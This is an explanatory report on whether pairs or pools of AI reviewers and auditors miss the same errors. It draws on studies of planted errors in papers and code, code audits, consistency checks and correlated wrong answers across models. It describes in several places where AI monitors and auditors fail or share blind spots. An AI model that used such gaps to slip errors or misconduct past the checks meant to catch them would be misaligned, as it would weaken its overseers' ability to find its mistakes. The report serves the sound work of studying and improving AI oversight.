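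Two reviewers who write very different comments may still have noticed the same problems. Suppose two reviewers notice the same 20 problems in a paper, and each writes up five of them at random. On average, a quarter of each list will appear in the other, which is about the overlap that Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured between human reviewers. Reviewers can also comment on the same paragraph for different reasons, so overlap in location can overstate how much they agree. To measure how often reviewers miss the same errors, researchers need a list of the errors in the paper.

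### Two AI reviews of the same planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 documents, five in each. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the documents in Korean, and they were divided equally between code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. GPT-5.4 and a new session of Claude each reviewed every document, and a program matched their comments to the planted errors.

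Of the 150 errors, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, including 35 that both found, and missed the other 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 (94 × 86 / 150), so the two models had some difficulty with the same errors. Still, Claude found 21 errors that GPT-5.4 missed, and GPT-5.4 found 29 that Claude missed.

The study compared this pair of reviews with two reviews by the same model. One of GPT-5.4's sessions failed, so its comparison leaves out one document and five errors.

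| Two reviews | Found, out of 150 errors | Found, out of 145 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 (42.7%) | |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) | 82 (56.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | | 76 (52.4%) |

Replacing the second Claude review with one by GPT-5.4 caught 21 more errors. But GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer, and the mixed pair caught only 6 more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, a difference that could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't show whether the improvement came from using a different model or a more capable one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different and cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude.

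Claude's three runs also varied a lot, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. Some of this variation may come from the matching program, which looked for Korean keywords even though Claude wrote 20 of its 30 first-run reviews in English. Nobody checked the matches by hand.

The models seemed to have different strengths. When both saw only the document, Claude had an F1 of 40.7 percent on code and GPT-5.4 had 29.8 percent. On tutorials, Claude had 24.5 percent and GPT-5.4 had 40.7 percent. A company that reviews reports containing both code and prose might benefit from using both models, even if neither is better overall.

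### What larger pools find, and what they cost

Pooling more reviewers raises recall further. In Litvak's study of psychology papers, the best single system found 71 of 100 planted errors, the general-purpose models together found 91, and adding two commercial review tools brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

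The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking tended to miss the same errors. If their misses were independent, the expected number of errors missed by all 11 would be about 0.02 out of 100, based on their recall. They all missed the seven remaining errors, which were all omissions. One of these omissions was a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Litvak had deleted it from the paper, which left open the possibility that the researchers had reported only the results they liked.

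The larger pool would also take much longer to check. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, while all 11 systems together made 3,641, including duplicates. The 22 extra errors therefore came with over 3,000 extra comments, and an unknown share of those were false alarms.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on 24 papers from eight fields. A review system called OpenAIReview found 71.6 percent of the planted errors when it used GPT-5.5, and 83.3 percent when the researchers pooled its results across six models. The 95 percent interval for the gain runs from 8 to 15 percentage points. But a language model had created the errors, and when the researchers examined 40 of them by hand, they judged only 33 to be definite errors, so some of the 16.7 percent that every model missed may not have been errors.

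A second reviewer can also help by using different evidence. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested 12 systems on 357 planted errors. On astrophysics papers, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited works found 46.7 percent of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7 percent. This advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature. The best system for numerical errors in astrophysics found 91.1 percent of them by writing and running its own Python checks.

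### Eight readings of the same code

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured false alarms alongside recall and used natural errors in code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions for 540 problems in two rounds. Dong called a function defective if it passed the tests that Claude could see but failed a larger hidden set, and compared the 110 defective functions with 150 that passed both sets. These defects were harder to find than most bugs because the visible tests had already removed the obvious ones.

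The main auditor was GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. It read each function's description, visible tests and code, then decided whether to block the function. In a single reading, it blocked 10.7 percent of the defective functions. Over eight readings, it blocked 30.0 percent of the defective functions at least once, but also 16.0 percent of the correct ones.

If each reading had an independent 10.7 percent chance of blocking each defective function, eight readings would have blocked about 60 percent of them. Actual recall was half that because some defects were much easier to notice than others, and later readings often flagged the same ones again. Dong found diminishing returns, but the eighth reading still added about two percentage points.

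Other models and instructions gave very different results.

| Auditor | Defective functions blocked | Correct functions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Terra, Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Terra with an added instruction, eight readings | 60.9% | 36.7% |

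Claude Sonnet often reported problems but did not rate them serious enough to block the function, so its low recall doesn't show that it failed to detect problems. If any reported problem had counted as blocking, it would have flagged 59.1 percent of the defective functions and 34.0 percent of the correct ones. Dong's system set Claude to give nearly the same answer each time, so repeated readings added little.

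The last two rows matter most for deciding whether to add a second model. The added instruction, a single sentence, told Terra to look for behaviour that the visible tests didn't cover. With it, Terra caught 67 defects, while the three models together caught 53 at almost the same false alarm rate. Dong didn't test this difference, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. But the result suggests that a company should find out how many more errors the first model would catch if allowed to raise as many false alarms as the pair before paying for a second.

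### Errors that the instructions don't settle

The three models did not flag 57 of the 110 defective functions in any of their 20 readings. Two models examined these 57 and agreed that for 44 of them, the description didn't determine the answer the hidden tests expected.

Suppose a function should return the average time between a pump's failures, but its description doesn't specify what to return if the pump has never failed. The function returns zero, while the hidden test accepts only an empty value. Neither the model nor an expert could tell from the description and the code that this is wrong, so unclear instructions are a plausible cause of joint misses. An expert who knows why the company wants the figure might still notice the problem, or ask.

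The evidence for this explanation is limited. Two models and no people rated the functions, and one of the models had also run the study under Dong's direction. Unclear instructions also didn't always prevent a defect from being flagged. The two models called 68 of the 110 defective functions unclear, and at least one reading flagged 43 of those 68 after Dong added more models and readings.

Dong also tested whether clearer instructions would help. A model added one rule to each of 32 unclear descriptions, and the auditor read the same code again. With the added rule, the auditor correctly explained the fault in nine functions. It explained none with the original descriptions, or with added text of the same length that was meant to clarify nothing. The nine functions came from only five problems, and a test that accounts for this gave a p-value of 0.06. In 23 of the 32 cases, the model had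 guessed the intended behaviour wrongly, so the added rule contradicted the hidden tests, and the auditor explained none of those faults.

### When every part of a report agrees

Dong's study of scientific results compared an internal consistency check with a model auditor. Dong prepared 74 small sets of documents, each containing a program, its run log, a results file and a report, and made a faulty copy of each set. In 49 copies, the documents were inconsistent with each other. In the other 25, the log, results file and report all gave the same wrong figure, which was either 1,000 times too large or 5 percent off.

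The consistency check traced each number in the report to its source. The auditor was a language model that read each set four times.

| Sets of documents | Flagged by the consistency check | Flagged by the model auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 49 that disagreed | 49 | 49, after seeing the check's findings |
| 25 with the same wrong figure throughout | 0 | 23 |
| 74 with no planted fault | 0 | 12 |

The consistency check could not have caught the 25 fabricated results, because the documents it compared all agreed. The auditor caught 23 of them, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, the code gave a result of 1 and the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 catches rested on wrong calculations, so the auditor had a sound reason to reject 21 of the results.

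The auditor raised 12 flags on sets with no planted fault. Eight pointed to real mistakes in how the sets had been prepared, and the other four were false alarms. Counting all 12 as false alarms would have tripled the auditor's false-alarm count on these documents.

Rerunning the program and comparing its output with the report missed four faults in which the figures were close to zero, because the comparison treated such small differences as rounding. This check also can't catch a mistake in the program itself. In the pump example, the script would reproduce the time-zone error every time it ran.

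Dong's third comparison used 280 tables of scientific data, half of them with a planted fault such as mixed units or duplicated rows. A program written from the data's documentation flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables, and the model auditor flagged 65. Their flags overlapped on 45 tables, so together they flagged 112 and missed 28. If they had missed tables independently, both would have missed about 26, so overall their misses were close to independent.

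That total combines very different results for different types of fault. The auditor caught none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which one column had been shuffled, but it caught 20 faulty tables that the program missed. It flagged one of these on the grounds that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres couldn't have an average radius of 1.6, a figure that was in a different unit. The program raised no false alarms, so adding the auditor caught 20 more faults and wrongly flagged only four of the 140 clean tables. The auditor did badly on faults that required comparing many rows, even though the tables had only 120. This may be a serious limitation for a pump report based on thousands of sensor readings.

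### Models that give the same wrong answer

Comparing two models' answers can expose an error only if the answers differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On the first leaderboard, which covered 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. On the second, which covered 349 models and had more answer choices per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

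Suppose one model makes 100 errors and a second model also errs on 50 of those questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 50, comparing their answers would miss 30 errors and expose the other 70. The comparison would expose more if the second model's wrong answers were random.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and considers the probabilities a model gives to each answer.

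Errors in the answer key could explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will count as making the same mistake, and this will happen most often with accurate models. Some questions may also have one wrong answer that is much more plausible than the rest. People might choose that answer too, but the study didn't test people on these questions.

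Shared errors also affect automatic grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own were marked correct. A company that uses one model to estimate another's error rate could underestimate it for the same reason.

Repeated errors can also depend on how a question is presented. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined GPT-4.1's answers to difficult science questions. In 28 percent of the distinct cases, all the samples agreed on a wrong answer for everyone who ran the test. But when the researchers shuffled the options in 48 questions, the model's most common answer stayed the same in only 56 percent of cases. Changing the prompt may therefore expose some errors that sampling the same prompt again would miss. For a long report, that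 could mean giving the model the data files in a different order or rewording the request.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have had experts review the same long outputs that researchers also scored for sampling consistency or per-claim confidence, so there is no measured rate at which an expert and either check miss the same errors.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) is probably the closest study. The researchers asked whether users could tell confident wrong answers from confident correct ones, using the small language model that runs on Apple devices. They trained a classifier on 15 features that a user can see, such as answer length, hedging words and stated confidence, rather than recruiting users. On 3,019 short answers, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.55. In a separate test, comparing five samples gave an AUROC of 0.75 on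 trivia and 0.79 on school maths problems.

This suggests that sampling can catch errors that can't be detected from the style of an answer. But experts don't rely only on style, as the warranty example showed, so the classifier is a poor stand-in for an expert, though a reasonable one for a reader who knows nothing about the subject.

Each of the other studies supplies part of the missing comparison. Kim, Yoon and colleagues used experts and long papers, but had no list of known errors. Dong tested a real internal consistency check on known errors, without human reviewers. The auditor's success on the fabricated results shows that a reader who recalculates the figures can catch what a consistency check misses, but not that a busy expert would recalculate them. Most readers of the heart study didn't do even simple subtraction. Meyer and colleagues identified which wrong answers passed a sampling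 check, but didn't test whether people would have noticed them.

Planted errors can't easily fill this gap, because they make sampling look better than it is. If a researcher changes a correct figure in a model's report, new samples will probably give the original figure, since the model has no tendency to make the planted mistake, and the check will flag the change. Token probabilities have a similar problem, since a model may assign a low probability to a figure it wouldn't have written. To test either check fairly, researchers need natural errors, and they have to find them without relying on the reviewers or checks they are testing.

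Researchers could have models write long reports on datasets that already have carefully verified analyses. Experts would review the reports without seeing the results of any automatic check. Separately, the researchers would generate new reports from the same prompts and collect the model's confidence in each claim. They could then record whether the expert and each check caught each known error, along with all false alarms.

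Such a study wouldn't need to be very large. In the earlier example of a report with 100 errors, the expert and the check would both miss about 30 if their misses were independent, and the number would usually fall between 25 and 35. A count of 42 would be strong evidence that they have trouble with the same errors. The researchers would need more than 100 errors if many came from the same few reports, because one early mistake can cause several others.
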